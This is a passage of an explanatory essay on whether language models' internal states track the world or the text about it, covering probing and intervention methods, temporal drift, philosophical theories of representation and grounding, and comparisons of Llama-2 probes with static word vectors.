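# Whether language models track the world or text about it, and how they adapt when the world changes

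## How the world reaches a language model, and what tracking means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A surrounding program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly everything the network has learned about the world comes from writing. This raises the question of whether its internal states follow the facts or the way people write about them. A more practical question is what happens to those states, and to the model's answers, after the facts change.

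### Training, prompts and activations

Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, state the aim as a formula: find the weights θ that maximise the average, over all documents in the corpus, of

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t. The sum rises whenever the network gives more probability to the token that really came next. The formula has no term for truth. A false sentence in the corpus pulls on the weights just as a true one does, and whatever the network picks up about the world at this stage is a by-product of predicting text.

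Developers first pretrain a model on a huge corpus, which yields a base model that continues the text it receives. They then post-train it on much smaller collections of example conversations, human ratings and tasks, which turns it into an instruction-tuned model that answers requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Post-training can also change the year a model treats as current. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that the verb tenses a base model predicts imply a current year at the end of its pretraining data, while those of an instruction-tuned model imply a year close to the end of its post-training data.

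When training ends, the weights stop changing. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a model from before 2023, which may assign a higher probability to Paris Saint-Germain than to Inter Miami when a user asks which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. Researchers are working on models whose weights can keep changing after training. In October 2026 Google Research described a "sleep" phase in which a model moves information it took in during use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reported only test results and no product built on the method.

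A model in use has one more source, the prompt, which is the text supplied with a question. It may include a newspaper article or search results. The prompt changes what the network computes on that occasion but not its weights. If the prompt includes the announcement of Messi's transfer, the same frozen model can name the right club. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce without such help.

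The network turns input into output by computing activations, which are vectors of numbers at each layer for each token. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from and adds to one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Researchers often train a linear probe to find out what information an activation contains. For example, they run the model on a few thousand city names, record an activation vector a for each, and fit a weighted sum w·a + b to the cities' latitudes. If the same sum then predicts the latitudes of cities not used in the fitting, the activations contain information about latitude that a linear function can extract.

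A probe can find a world model that the network doesn't use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a network in which one part of an activation vector contains a model of the world, but the later layers read only the other part. A probe would find the world model even though it has no effect on the output. Probes on long vectors can also succeed trivially, because a weighted sum of thousands of numbers can fit many things. One check is to replace the trained layers with a random function and see whether a probe does as well on its output.

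To test whether a model uses information it represents, experimenters change an activation during a run and watch the output. Li and colleagues describe an early case from 2017, in which Alec Radford and two co-authors trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activation of a single neuron reflected the sentiment of the review. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. Activation patching is a variant that copies the activation from another run instead of setting it by hand. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), changes to an internal state must alter behaviour systematically and predictably for the state to count as having a causal role. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because several layers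 of a transformer may read and rewrite the same information, so a change at one layer may not be enough to affect the output.

Both methods require access to activations, which outside researchers have only for models with published weights. Most of the internal evidence therefore comes from open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

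### The chain from world to text to internal state

Let W stand for the state of the world, T for the text record (the body of writing a model was trained on) and R for an internal state of the model. The causal order is

W → T → R

Li and colleagues describe much the same chain, with an "observation function" that turns the world into data, and note that the probing literature doesn't always distinguish the world from the data. The two are easy to confuse when, for example, a latitude probe takes its target from W but the network received only T.

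Some information about the world is lost before training begins, because an event reaches the training data only if someone notices it, writes it down and publishes it, a crawler collects the page, and a filter keeps it. Alaswad and colleagues treat a text x as a draw from a distribution P(x|s), where s is the state of the world. Different states can produce the same sentence, and one state can produce many sentences. They conclude that text alone doesn't fully determine the state, and that more text may not fix this. The argument depends on this set-up, and the paper's one experiment doesn't test it directly. In a game with written rules, agents with access to the game state won about 79 per cent of the time and language models about 11 per cent, which is evidence about planning over many moves more than about knowledge of facts.

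The record also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that documents from different years within one large pretraining corpus can differ about as much as documents from two different corpora. The estimated probability that a document is AI-written rises sharply in recent years. Machine-written text adds a loop to the chain, because one model's internal states shape the text used to train the next. This can happen without anyone observing the world again.

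If W affects R only through T, a theorem of information theory applies, the data-processing inequality:

I(W;R) ≤ I(W;T)

I(W;R) is the mutual information between the world and the model's internal state, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A model's internal states can hold no more information about the world than the text record does, however large the network. Suppose two people are equally likely to hold an office, so learning which one does provides one bit of information. If the whole record were one report from a source that is right nine times in ten, it would carry about 0.53 bits, and no amount of training on it could yield more. Ten independent reports of the same quality would carry nearly the whole bit.

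The ceiling applies to the record as a whole, so a model can combine a birth date from one document with a death date from another to work out an age that no document states. The model can also disagree with the majority of documents without violating the inequality. When a prompt C adds text, the ceiling becomes I(W;T,C), so a search result can supply information that the weights lack.

### Tracking as a counterfactual

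An internal state tracks a fact if the state would have been different had the fact been different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to analyse knowledge. In *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, Barrington lists Nozick's four conditions for a person to know that p: p is true; the person believes p; if p were false, the person would not believe it; and if p were true in slightly different circumstances, the person would still believe it.

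Most epistemologists now reject the third condition as a requirement for knowledge. The main reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, is that under this condition a man can know that he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. This is a problem for a theory of knowledge, but not for tracking in the sense of a plain dependence between a fact and a state, which a thermometer has. Theories of representation differ on what else a state would need to be about its fact.

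One of Nozick's cases comes close to the position of a language model. A grandmother watches her grandson run around outside and correctly believes that he is well. If he had been ill, he would have stayed at home and the family would have lied to spare her, so her belief seems not to track his health. Nozick answered that her method must be held fixed. If her grandson had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed. A language model has no equivalent of looking. It relies on what people write, as the grandmother would have relied on what her family told her, so its states track a fact only to the extent that people would have written something else if the fact had been different.

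The method held fixed must not be described so narrowly that it includes the evidence itself. Barrington points out that no belief would then track anything, because the evidence could not vary. For a language model, it makes sense to hold fixed how developers collect, filter and train on text, and to let the documents vary as they would have if the facts had been different. Applied to a model, Nozick's fourth condition means that a state that tracks a fact should stay the same when only the phrasing changes.

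### Where facts and writing come apart

When a fact is well documented, a model state that tracks the text about it also tracks the fact itself. If Paris were three hundred kilometres further south, atlases, timetables and weather reports would be different, and so would the activations of any model trained on them. Li and colleagues note that simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of things like geography and social structure, before any network has processed them. If a probe can read latitude from a model's activations, that result is equally consistent with the model tracking the world and with it tracking text.

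An experiment can tell the two apart only where the facts and the writing diverge. That happens in several places:

- A fact has changed, and documents from before the change outnumber those from after it.
- An error is popular, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, and writers repeat it more often than they correct it.
- Something is so obvious, or so local, that hardly anyone writes it down.
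- A familiar fact turns up in unfamiliar wording, so that the fact is the same and the text no longer resembles the record.
- Something happens after the record ends. (Where it ends differs from subject to subject, and the developer's official date is only a guide.)

Suppose an office passes from Alder to Birch on 1 January 2025, and a text record ending that December contains 1,000 documents that name the office-holder. All 850 documents from before the handover name Alder. Of the 150 from 2025, 100 name Birch and 50 still name Alder, because some pages were not updated and others were copied from them. In total, Alder appears in 900 documents and Birch in 100.

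In research on data streams, a drift is abrupt when the change is complete in a single step, and gradual when old and new coexist for a time (*CaDrift*, 2026). The handover was abrupt in W, because the office changed hands in a day, but gradual in T, because the record took longer to change.

When asked simply "Who holds the office?", a system that mirrors counts gives Alder a probability of 0.9 and Birch 0.1. If it always outputs the most likely name, it always answers Alder. A system that infers a change of office treats the documents as dated evidence. Only one person holds the office at a time, and Birch's name appears only from January 2025, so it answers Birch. The 850 older documents are not evidence against this answer, because they are what one would expect if Alder had held the office until then.

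Adding a date to the question alters both results, if the counting system counts only documents from the year in question.

| Question | System that mirrors counts | System that infers a change of office |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the office? | Alder, 90% | Birch |
| Who held it in 2020? | Alder, 100% | Alder |
| Who held it in 2025? | Birch, 67% | Birch |
| Who holds it in 2027? | No matching documents; perhaps Alder, from the overall count | Birch, with less confidence |

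Adding the date 2025 to the question raises Birch from 10 to 67 per cent in the counting system, even though that system does not represent succession. Correct answers to dated questions are therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred who followed whom. The undated question and the question about 2027 distinguish the two systems better. However, a system that infers the handover perfectly will still answer Alder to the undated question if it takes the current year to be 2024.

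*Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tests real models with dated questions. It records when each fact was true (for example, Barack Obama was president from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017), puts a date before the question, and checks whether the model gives the answer a higher probability when the date falls within that period than when it falls outside it. On the reasoning above, a system of dated counts could pass this test. Only measurement can show how far real models lean towards the older name when the question has no date.

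Temporal information in the prompt doesn't always help, either. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) tested whether models can estimate how often the answer to a question changes. Adding temporal context generally improved the estimates when that rate depends on circumstances, with gains above 40 per cent in some cases, but often made no difference or made them worse when the rate is stable.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

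Changing conditions can cause two different problems, covariate shift and concept shift. Here x is an input, such as a question, and y is the right answer to it. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, as when people ask questions in new words. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses these definitions, but calls concept shift "concept drift", and adds label shift, a change in how common each answer is.

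*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes covariate shift for a language model as unfamiliar vocabulary, styles or structures. Its example of concept shift is a negative word that becomes a compliment in slang.

Temporal drift, the growing gap between what a fixed model holds and what is true now, is mainly concept shift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. For example, "Who holds the office?" has a different right answer in 2025 than in 2024. The question leaves out the time of asking, t. P(y|x) changes as t changes, but P(y|x,t) does not, since the holder in 2020 will always have been Alder. Writing the date into the question thus turns a changed answer into a changed input. The old answers stay right, and the remaining difficulty is with questions about 2027, which resemble little in the record.

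Holzinger and Colletti stress that the two kinds of change mostly occur together in practice. One of their datasets contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, labelled by sex. Hairstyles and clothing change over the decades, and a hairstyle can also stop being a reliable sign of sex. Across this dataset and two collections of text, the models that relied on sharp local features were the most accurate within their training period but lost accuracy fastest afterwards. Frozen pretrained encoders were less accurate at first but lost accuracy more slowly. These models were all classifiers and rating predictors, so the result is only weak evidence of how a language model's stored facts become outdated.

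The remedies differ too. A model may need no new information to handle new wording, provided its internal states follow the fact and not the phrasing. Birch's case is harder because the model has to take proper account of the 100 documents in the record despite the 900 others. If a third office-holder is appointed after the record ends, the data-processing inequality implies that the weights contain little information about who it is, beyond what a model can guess from fixed terms of office or a published shortlist. The model has to get the name from further training or the prompt.

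## What would make an internal state be about the world

Representing something takes more than tracking it, because a representation can be wrong about its object. A map that puts Oslo in Sweden is wrong about Oslo, but it is still a map of Scandinavia. Philosophers disagree about what else a state needs to count as a representation, and their theories lead to different conclusions about language models.

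Suppose the latitude probe's output, z = w·a + b, is near 60 when the input mentions Oslo, near 49 for Paris and near 30 for Cairo. The output could be about latitude, about what people write about latitude, or about nothing. Two possible mistakes help to separate the theories. In a model error, the text record correctly puts a small town at 42° N, but z is 52. In a record error, a misprint in an old gazetteer has spread to every document that mentions the town, so the whole record puts it at 52° N, and z is also 52.

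### Four accounts, one activation

On the simplest account, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. z easily meets this standard for latitude, because it carries information about latitude by way of the text record. But z also carries information about average temperature, the length of a December day, the figure in the atlas and the words that tend to appear near a city's name. The account gives no reason to say that z represents latitude rather than any of these. It also can't explain what it is for the model to make an error, because if z doesn't fit the pattern for one town, that only makes it a slightly weaker correlate of latitude.

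Many philosophers therefore add that the system must use the information. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Later stages of processing rely on these neurons to guide behaviour. For z to meet this condition, later layers must read it when the model answers a question about geography.

A rival account is based on resemblance. A set of internal states corresponds structurally to a set of things if the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things. For example, z places Paris closer to Oslo than to Cairo, which matches their actual distances. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses the rat's place cells as the standard example. Each cell is most active at one location, and cells for neighbouring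 locations tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the rat uses this network to find the shortest way to a goal. The resemblance account handles model errors better, because a map with one town out of place still matches the country as a whole.

However, a researcher with enough freedom to choose what corresponds to what can match almost any structure to almost any other. Williams therefore adopts a further requirement that most defenders of the account roughly agree on. The system must perform some task, the outcome must depend on a component that resembles the things relevant to the task, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is.

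Williams applies this to a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' activations for colour words with a standard coordinate system for colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match. The match could be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with some third structure. For instance, words for similar colours may appear in similar sentences, and the activations may mirror the sentences. A text-only model also seems to have only textual tasks, in which case the things relevant to its success would be texts. Williams thinks anyone who claims that such models represent things outside language must answer this challenge, but he considers the claim a live empirical possibility.

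In the third account, teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on its function, which depends on its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it. Similarly, a state represents latitude if evolution or learning preserved it because it carried information about latitude. This account clearly defines error as a failure to perform that function. In Kanizsa's triangle, an optical illusion, edge neurons respond where there is no edge, so they fail to do what evolution selected them for. An error in a model would be the same kind of failure.

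According to the last account, a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers going back to the people who first used the name for it. This might explain how the word "Oslo" in a model's output refers to Oslo. It doesn't apply to the internal state z, because z is not a word in anyone's language. The output can also refer to Oslo without the model representing Oslo, just as a photocopy of a letter can mention Oslo without the photocopier representing anything.

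The accounts differ most over the record error, where z agrees with every document and disagrees with the town.

| Account | What z needs to represent latitude | Verdict on the record error |
|---|---|---|
| Information, plus use | It correlates with latitude, and later layers use it | None, because z correlates with latitude and with the record |
| Structural correspondence | Its pattern across cities matches the map, and the match explains success at a task | Wrong if the task concerns places, right if the task is to predict text |
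| Selection | Training kept it because it carried information about latitude | Wrong if its function concerns the town, right if it concerns the documents |
| Inherited reference | Not applicable | The sentence "The town lies at 52° N" is false, whatever z represents |

### The octopus and the community of speakers

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, sets out their definitions. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In outline, the argument is:

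1. A language model's training data consist only of form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. A learner that receives only one side of a relation can't learn the relation.
4. Therefore a language model can't learn meaning from its training data.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) supports its argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Its replies look sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, so when A mentions coconuts, it has no way to connect the signal with the objects.

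The first premise fits pretraining better than post-training, where people's judgements about answers also affect the weights. The third is doubtful if it means that form holds no information about the other side. Suppose the islands lie on the same parallel, and A always telegraphs news of sunset an hour after B does. To predict the messages well, the octopus needs an internal state that represents a delay of one hour. Since the earth turns fifteen degrees an hour, that state tracks how far apart the islands are. If they were thirty degrees apart, the delay would be two hours. Defenders of the argument can accept this and reply that the octopus has only a number that helps it predict signals, and no idea that the number concerns islands.

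That reply relies on the second premise, which is a definition. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, no finding about z could show that a model has grasped meaning, and no finding could refute the definition. But z could still represent latitude in a system that intends nothing. Williams notes that, strictly speaking, Bender and Koller ask whether a model understands expressions, which is a separate question from whether it has internal representations.

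Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in 2024 with the fourth account. Rhee describes their view and a related one by Koch, which covers proper names and some other basic terms. People refer to Napoleon, or to the mathematician Peano, without having met them. The community's history of using a name connects it to the person more than anything the individual speaker has seen or believes. The strings in a training corpus have such histories, so they are more than bare form, and a model that takes up the words can use them to refer.

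This last step is the weakest. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects it, arguing that an expression can usually mean several things, that the speaker's intentions must settle which, and that language models lack the necessary kind of intentions. "Paris" may mean the city in France or the one in Texas. A model can usually tell from the context which one is relevant, and Rhee counts abilities like this towards reference. On his view, we never see an inner link between other people's words and objects, and we take them to refer because they make distinctions, accept corrections and return to earlier topics. An opponent can answer that choosing the right Paris is not the same as meaning it. Researchers could measure how reliably a model distinguishes the two cities, but that would not settle whether reliability is enough for reference.

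Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, objects that the octopus story equates a lack of causal contact with a lack of meaning. He treats grounding, the connection between a system's states and what they are about, as a matter of degree with three dimensions. He judges that current models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding, and therefore an elementary understanding of language. This makes the dispute less stark, but a sceptic who thinks intention is essential has no reason to accept the scale.

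### The vector grounding argument

Coelho Mollo and Millière address internal states directly. They start from a puzzle that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. A learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up strings of characters for ever without finding out what any of them stands for. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but if every vector relates only to other vectors, the same difficulty arises. The two philosophers call it the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, which look like this for a representation of Oslo:

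| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | The state and the city itself |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations | The word and an image of the harbour |
| Relational | A representation and other representations in the same system | "Oslo", "Norway" and "capital" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of two speakers | A user and a chatbot settle which Oslo they mean |
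| Epistemic | A representation and a store of information | The word and an entry in a gazetteer |

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other four kinds connect representations with one another. An image of the harbour needs something to make it an image of Oslo, just as the gazetteer entry needs something to make it about Oslo. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

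Adding cameras or a body therefore does not by itself solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded only this matching, so it is doubtful whether its states have the function of representing anything beyond how pictures and captions match.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of the argument, sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must have a suitable causal-informational relation to the thing it is about, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The first condition is easy to meet because the relation can be indirect. Most people know of enriched uranium only through others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A language model is connected to uranium in the same way, through what people have written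 about it.

The second condition is harder, because pretraining rewards nothing except the prediction of tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the proximate function, and argue that a state can also have an ultimate function that involves the world. Their main evidence is fine-tuning on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one. For a question x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, a common method called direct preference optimisation changes the weights to reduce

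−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the method holds π near π₀. The quantity falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were in the copy. If judges prefer "Oslo lies at about 60° N" to "Oslo lies at about 50° N", training strengthens the states that lead to the first answer. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, such states persist because they carry information about how things are, so their function is to track the world. A model that still makes mistakes can meet this condition, because what matters is that truth sets the standard of success.

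Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe the world than there are states of it, so training on prediction favours networks that recover the underlying variables. For example, a model that stores the latitudes of 10,000 cities can tell which city lies further north in any of the 49,995,000 pairs. But storing latitudes would save just as much space if every atlas were wrong, so the argument explains why a model would have a variable like z, but not why z would be about the earth instead of the atlases. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière put forward the claim about pretraining "more tentatively", and find it most plausible for formally constrained domains such as board games.

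Grindrod objected in 2024 that pretraining is responsible for most of what models can do, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether their internal states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate matters, since simple animals have meaningful internal states and a complex machine might have none. Their answer is consistent, and it implies that a base model with a usable z may not represent latitudes until it has had a fairly short round of further training.

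### Facts, beliefs and appropriate text

Facts about the world affect preference training only through the judge's choice, because the formula has no term for facts such as a city's latitude. Rome is slightly further north than New York. A judge who assumes the opposite and doesn't check will prefer the wrong answer, and the training will reinforce it.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, bases its challenge on the selection condition. It concludes that activation vectors and features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in annotations of model outputs. On this view, z represents a pattern in how writers use city names before fine-tuning, and what people believe about where cities are afterwards. In the record error, z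 would be correct at both stages.

On a selection account, the training objective helps determine what a state is for, so the ICML argument is compatible with a model having any ability. Its first conclusion therefore avoids what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy, a mistake about abilities in which one infers that predicting tokens is all a model does because it learned by predicting them.

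The claim about beliefs is harder to assess. z survived fine-tuning because it agreed with the judges, and the judges mostly agreed with the facts because people had measured them. Teleosemantics needs a reason to choose one link in this chain as the content of z. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations, it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has. This is reasonable up to a point, since latitude explains why travellers who rely on the answers arrive in the right place, and people's beliefs explain why the mistake about Rome persists. But then "z represents latitude" and "z represents what people believe about latitude" are both useful descriptions, and it matters much less which is correct.

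The conclusion also depends on how developers train a model. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training preserves some internal states because they help the system choose actions that succeed. Whether a gripper misses a cup does not depend on what an annotator believes.

The ICML paper's last claim is that competence about the world, at least in the case of understanding, doesn't require states directed at the world. The latitude case supports this. Two models could have the same text record and the same values of z, even if z is about latitude in one and about beliefs in the other. Both would place Oslo correctly and misplace the misprinted town. They would differ in what counts as an error in z, but not in how often they answer correctly.

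Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He asks what a language model represents in the way that a city map or a scientific model represents something for its users. Resemblance can't settle this, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Nor can the user's intention, because someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing it. He argues that what something represents depends instead on norms of appropriate use, which its makers or established practice set. Ruyant concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate texts that their makers have constructed. Developers construct this class by removing duplicates and texts with blacklisted words, filtering out texts that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and then training the model towards outputs that people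 rate well. On this view, a model's answer about Oslo is an invented example of an appropriate text.

This fits how developers build models, and it explains why fluent false answers are a normal product of the system. But Ruyant's account also allows established practice to set norms. Millions of people now ask chatbots factual questions, and developers advertise accuracy. If that practice counts as appropriate use, the same reasoning suggests a model can represent both cities and texts about them. Ruyant's question also concerns the model as a whole, so z could have its own content under any of the other accounts.

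### Where experiments can help

Experiments can test whether the model uses z. Lyon lies at about 46° N and Amsterdam at about 52° N. If an experimenter adds ten to z whenever the input mentions Lyon, and the model then answers that Lyon is further north than Amsterdam, later layers rely on z for that comparison. The structural account calls for a graded version of this test, in which the experimenter gradually scrambles the order of the cities along z and checks whether the answers get worse as the order does. Testing Williams's worry about a third structure requires places whose names or usual descriptions suggest the wrong latitude, such as Paris, Texas, at about 34° N.

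Experimenters can also test whether "latitude" is the right label for z. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts. For example, z might represent something closer to a blend of latitude, climate and how travel writers describe the north. If so, changing z should also alter answers about winter clothing, by an amount that the blend predicts better than latitude does.

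Researchers could also test part of the ICML claim about redirection by fine-tuning a model with judges who share a false belief about certain cities. The model's answers would presumably follow the judges' belief, but the effect on z is less obvious. It might shift to the false latitudes, or it might keep the old ones while later layers learn to give a different answer. The second result would count against the claim that fine-tuning redirects the representation, at least for this state.

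No experiment on a text-only model can show whether its internal state z tracks a town's actual latitude or the latitude given by the documents as a whole, because the town's position affects z only through the documents. All sides accept this, and disagree only about whether z is wrong when every document is wrong.

Experiments also can't settle whether a state's history matters to what it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. Every probe, intervention and conversation would give the same result for both networks. On their account, z represents latitude in the trained network but nothing in the Swamp LLM until further training gives it a history.

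## Decoding places and dates from a model's activations

The latitude probe has a real counterpart. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, and obtained a recognisable map of the world. They concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model". The map is weaker evidence for this conclusion if something other than a world model could also have produced it.

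### The probe and its score

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each place name through the model and recorded the activation at the name's last token. For n names, the activations form a matrix A with n rows and one column for each number in the vector, 4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 model. A second matrix Y contains the latitudes and longitudes. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

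and the solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which helps to keep the probe from fitting accidental features of the training places. The experimenters choose λ by cross-validation within the training set, then score the probe on places outside it.

The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

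where yᵢ is the true value for place i, ŷᵢ the probe's prediction and ȳ the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always gives the mean scores 0, and anything worse than the mean has a negative score. Since the formula squares the errors, a few very large ones can cost more than many moderate ones.

The six datasets of names came from sources such as DBpedia, which extracts facts from Wikipedia, and the archive of the *New York Times*. For most of the places and artworks, Gurnee and Tegmark kept only those whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views over three years. These are the scores of linear probes 60 per cent of the way through the model's layers:

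| What the probe predicts | Names | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
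| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural network probes did little better than linear ones, which suggests that the information is available in linear form. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered the score.

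Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the geometry in their own results could come entirely from the labels used to fit the probe. Suppose the model has one feature for "is in France", another for "is in Japan", and so on. A probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the true location than the place's own prediction did, so random guesses would score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its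 own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them to ours, but they accepted that features for groups of countries could give the same result.

### The same probe on word vectors

A static word embedding assigns each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it. Researchers recovered geographic information from such vectors long before Llama-2. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan reconstructed the relative positions of cities with latent semantic analysis, an early method of this kind. Gupta and colleagues in 2015 and Konkol and colleagues in 2017 used regression on word vectors to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries.

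Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed early language models for city coordinates and found that they did no better than word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities, and that the largest model Liétard and colleagues studied was about 200 times smaller than Llama-2-70B. The criticism was fair, but Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own much larger datasets.

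*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) represented each of the published places and historical figures by the average of its name's word vectors, without running the names through a network. It then fitted the same ridge probe with the same division into training and test items. Three standard sets of word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Barenholtz's own probes of Llama-2-7B gave 0.87 and 0.78, close to the published figures.

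A place name's vector can carry information about longitude through its associations with other words. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors were more similar to those of place names farther east or west. British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred" were closer to eastern places, and words connected with American universities and cities were closer to western ones. "Dengue" and "Mozambican" were closer to southern places. No single word gives a coordinate, but the correlations between similarity and location reached 0.45, and a regression can combine hundreds of such clues.

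With averaged word vectors, all the places and people called "Paris" share one vector, and a name such as "Columbia University" becomes a mixture of two words. To avoid these problems, Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. The next table compares these entity vectors with Llama-2-7B and with Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open research model, on the places and people that have entity vectors. "Order within country" is the correlation between predictions and true values after subtracting each country's mean from both. Paired figures are for latitude and longitude.

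| Representation | Coordinates, R² | Median error | Order within country | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
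| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates, and their R² on year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. The comparison favours the vectors because each is already tied to a specific place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name. The vectors also have the advantage of being trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough, and doesn't treat them as a fair rival to a transformer.

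The median error in kilometres is more informative than R² here. Pythia and the entity vectors have almost the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. Presumably Pythia places most names fairly well and a minority very badly, and the squared errors of that minority lower its R² to about the level of the entity vectors.

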